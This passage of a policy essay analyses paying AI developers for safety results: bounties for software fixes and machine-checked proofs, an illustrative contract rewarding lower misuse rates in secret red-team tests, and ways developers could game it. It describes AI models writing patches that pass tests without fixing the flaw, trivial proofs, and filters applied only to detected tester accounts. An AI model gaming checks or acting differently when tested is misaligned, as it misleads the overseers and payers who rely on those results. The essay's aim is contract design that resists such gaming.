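The price should also depend on how dangerous each flaw is, but the developer shouldn't decide that. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If a payer offered $10,000 for fixing each critical or high-severity flaw and $1,000 for fixing any other, 1,000 fixes would cost $9.2 million using Claude's ratings and $5.6 million using the maintainers'.

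Some of these flaws would have been fixed anyway. VulnCheck found several ledger entries where the maintainer seems to have released a fix before Anthropic reported the flaw. Another organisation had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. A contract could exclude any flaw that somebody else reported first. It could also use a method from Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before it releases the details, so a verifier can later check that nobody has changed them.

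Even a released fix may not work. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two AI models on six serious flaws. The models rarely repaired a flaw completely. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit it, or added code that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. Six flaws is a small sample, and newer models may do better, but a payer should still hold back some money until a second team has tried to break the repaired software.

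Machine-checked proofs are easier to verify. Each is a mathematical argument that a program always behaves in a stated way, and a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anyone with the proof and the checker can repeat the check, so it matters very little who pays the verifier.

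But a proof covers only what its statement covers. The proofs show that 239 small test programs built from those libraries won't crash on inputs under 64 megabytes in a simplified model of a computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). This guarantee is useful but doesn't make the libraries safe in every other respect. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) shows that a checker can also accept a proof of something trivial, such as a condition true of every number. A developer paid for each proof could produce thousands of these. The payer should therefore write the statements and pay the developer only for proving them.

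The parties would also need to revise the contract's prices often. Anthropic says that this kind of work used to take years of expert effort. A price based on that effort would have been far too high as soon as Claude could do the work.

Payments for fixes and proofs could therefore work well, but they would make software safer rather than AI models. A developer could earn millions by repairing other people's programs while its own models became better at breaking into them.

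### An illustrative contract for resistance to misuse

Secret tests come closer to measuring the safety of the developer's own product. Outside testers pose as criminals and try to get useful help from the model. Whether the model recognises a test matters less here, because a model that refuses requests that look like a real criminal's will probably refuse the criminal too.

The example contract below uses invented figures. The payer is a large customer, which can make part of the price of an ordinary purchase depend on results.

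| Term | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Payer | A government department spends $1 billion a year on the developer's AI services. Up to $100 million of this depends on test results. |
| Length | The contract lasts three years. |
| Measure | Each quarter, testers make 4,000 attempts to get useful help with breaking into computers. They work on random days, use ordinary customer accounts and can spend a full day on each attempt. |
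| Baseline | The testers make the same attempts on a stored copy of the model that the developer was selling six months before negotiations began. |
| Payment | The developer earns up to $25 million a quarter, in proportion to how far its success rate for attackers falls below the old model's. |
| Honest users | The developer earns nothing if its current model refuses clearly more legitimate requests from security workers than the old model did. |
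| Held-back payment | The department pays half of the money after each quarter and keeps the other half for two years. |
| Verifier | The department assigns the testers and pays them a fixed fee. |
| Re-checks | A second team repeats a random fifth of the attempts. The testers earn a bonus if their results match. |
| Incidents | The developer searches its records every quarter and reports serious misuse within 72 hours. Reporting an incident doesn't reduce its payment. |
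| Concealment | A developer that hides an incident, or doesn't carry out the search, loses all the held-back money and pays a further $50 million. |
| Changes | Neither side can renegotiate the price, measure or baseline. The department keeps a second supplier ready. |

The baseline deals with a problem that a fixed target would create. Attackers' methods improve, so a model can become easier to misuse even if nobody changes it. Testing the old and current models with the same attacks separates the developer's progress from the attackers'. A first year might go like this:

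| Quarter | Successful attempts, old model | Successful attempts, current model | Reduction | Paid now | Held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 25% | $3.1 million | $3.1 million |
| 2 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 60% | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 3 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 80% | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 4 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 75% | $9.4 million | $9.4 million |

The developer earns $60 million over the year and has received $30 million of it by the end. Attackers succeed more often in the fourth quarter than in the third, but the developer earns nearly as much because the old model also does worse.

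With 4,000 attempts, luck has little effect on the payment. The 95% range for the third quarter's total runs from about $18 million to $21.5 million. The payment also has no threshold, so a developer can't lose the whole payment because of one unlucky test.

### How a developer might game it

The developer could try to identify the testers. If their accounts used similar payment details or followed similar schedules, it could quietly apply stricter filters to only those accounts. Volkswagen's software did something similar when it detected an emissions test. The department could make this harder by borrowing accounts from real businesses, and could reward any employee who reported the cheating.

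The developer could also increase its payment by making the old model less safe. Suppose the current model lets 2% of attempts succeed. If the old model let 4% succeed, the reduction is 50% and the developer earns $12.5 million for the quarter. If the developer had used looser filters on the old model and 8% had succeeded, it would earn $18.75 million, although the current model would be no safer. Using a model from six months before negotiations began as the baseline should prevent this in the first contract. After that, every developer would know that releasing a weak model might increase its later payments. The department could then compare each developer with its competitors instead of with its own old model.

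A less dishonest developer might move its staff to whatever the testers measure. This contract covers whether a model helps people break into computers, so the developer could reassign staff who work on keeping the model from helping with biological weapons. The department could add other dangers and choose among them at random each quarter, but the testers can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also can't test a model that only the developer's employees use.

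The measure exaggerates some improvements. Suppose a criminal makes one attempt from each of 100 accounts and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If that chance falls to 1%, the probability of at least one success is still 63%. The contract would pay for an 80% reduction, but the improvement would stop only about a third of such criminals. Measuring how much time and money a criminal needs to succeed would be better, though harder.

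The penalty for concealment might not be large enough either. After the first year, a developer caught hiding an incident could lose $80 million, including the held-back money. If it thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $16 million. A developer that expected to lose $20 million of business by admitting the incident would still do better financially by hiding it.

### How much money is enough?

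A 25-basis-point saving on $1 billion of debt is $2.5 million a year, which is tiny compared with a large AI developer's revenue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. At that rate, the two companies take in $2.5 million about every 13 minutes.

Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion in September. If delaying a model by a week cost Anthropic 5% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $62 million. The illustrative contract's first-year payment of $60 million would roughly cover one such delay. That might persuade a developer to finish a set of tests, but probably not to cancel a model.

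Smaller payments can still buy specific work. A developer deciding whether to keep ten engineers repairing open-source software would compare the payment with their salaries, and $5 million could easily be enough. The payment has to match what the change in decision would cost the developer, so a few million dollars is reasonable for fixes and proofs but far too little for delaying a release.

### Audits, fines and subsidies

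A payer could also use fines or rules to get more safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares these options in a model of a market where one company provides an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The businesses bear the cost of the system's mistakes, and both they and the provider can pay for extra safety training.

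Leaving the provider's own training aside, a simple version of the formula gives a business's yearly cost in millions of dollars as:

cost = h/k + c × k

Here k is the amount of safety training, c is the price of each unit and h sets the cost of accidents. If h is 100 and c is 1, the business does best by buying 10 units, so that accidents and training cost it $10 million each. The table shows four ways to make it buy 20 units, which would halve the number of accidents.

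| Policy | Business's total cost | Government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No policy (10 units) | $20 million | Pays nothing |
| Fines that quadruple the cost of each accident | $40 million | Collects $15 million |
| Audits that enforce a minimum of 20 units | $25 million | Pays for the audits |
| A subsidy for 75% of the training | $10 million | Pays $15 million |
| A payment for each accident avoided | $10 million | Pays $15 million |

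Tsoy doesn't consider the payment in the last row, but it fits the same formula. It gives the business the same incentive as the fine to prevent another accident, because one more accident costs the business the same amount under either policy. The business ends up $30 million better off with the payment than with the fine. If the business persuaded the government that it would otherwise have had twice as many accidents, it would receive $45 million and make a $20 million profit from its accidents and training combined.

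Tsoy concludes that audits and fines increase safety investment without much public money, but reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. Very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies increase safety investment and profits, but someone has to fund them.

The model also supports paying the developer rather than its business customers. The developer's safety training benefits every business that uses its AI, but the developer captures only part of that benefit in its fees. It may therefore do less safety training than would be best for the industry as a whole, and a subsidy could help correct this.

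These results depend on generous assumptions. Tsoy assumes that the government enforces every rule perfectly, but Gujarat's experience suggests that ordinary audits can fall far short of that. The model also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors, such as offensive replies or bad advice, which become rarer with more training data. It helps show who bears the cost of each policy, but it is a poor guide to how a frontier developer would treat a small chance of disaster.

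### Paying companies not to cause harm

Many people would object to any payment of this kind. People living downstream of a factory shouldn't have to pay it to stop poisoning their river. AI developers are also far richer than the charities that ran most social impact bonds. If taxpayers pay a developer to reduce a danger it created, they bear a cost that arguably should have been the developer's.

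Another objection is practical, because a payment for reducing harm gives more to a company that starts with more of it. A careful developer whose model already refuses to help almost every criminal would have little left to improve and would earn less than a careless rival. Such payments also make a risky business more profitable, which could attract more companies and investment, so the total danger might grow even as each model became safer.

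These objections are strongest when the company already has a legal duty to prevent the harm. They are much weaker when the developer repairs open-source software it didn't write, because it doesn't owe the public that service. The illustrative contract falls between these cases. The department is a customer paying more for a better product, which is normal in business, but much of the benefit goes to people the developer's model might otherwise have harmed.

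Developers could instead fund the payments themselves. A government could charge each one 0.1% of its revenue and return the money according to test results. At the rate OpenAI and Anthropic earned revenue in July, this would raise $100 million a year from the two companies. Developers with poor results would pay more than they got back, and the difference would go to those with better results. However, with only a few companies taking part, each would have a reason to lobby for tests that suited it, and the government would need to stop them from agreeing on a low standard.

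### Required procedures and rare disasters

American state laws currently rely much more on procedures and disclosure than on measured results. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the main requirements, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits.

| State | Main duties | In force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
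| New York | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone is a weak deterrent, though breaking the law could cost a developer far more in lawsuits and lost customers.

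A payer shouldn't reward a developer for publishing a framework or filing a report that the law already requires. But legal requirements could make the developer's results easier to verify. A verifier could compare incident reports with the developer's own records, and whistleblower protection would make concealment riskier.

For the rarest harms, requiring procedures is probably better than paying for results. A rule can require a developer to protect its models from theft, even if this costs $100 million. An auditor can check the protection this year, much as nuclear insurers inspect power plants.

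The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows which procedures would prevent an AI catastrophe, and a procedure that worked on one model may fail on the next. A company can also follow a procedure honestly and be wrong, as Anthropic was when it didn't know that its tests had internet access.

Drills would turn some procedures into measurable results. Over a year, an auditor could secretly plant records of 100 fake break-ins among a developer's real records, then count how many the developer found and reported within 72 hours. If it caught 90 in that time, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 83% to 94%, which is precise enough to base payment on. At $100,000 each, the developer would earn $9 million.

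This would also correct the worst feature of a bonus for having few incidents, which is that it penalises a developer for searching its records carefully. Here, a more thorough search would earn the developer more money and might also uncover real break-ins. The developer could still learn to recognise the fakes, so the auditor would have to copy real incidents closely and change the details often. The drill also couldn't measure how well the developer would detect a kind of misbehaviour the auditor had never imagined.
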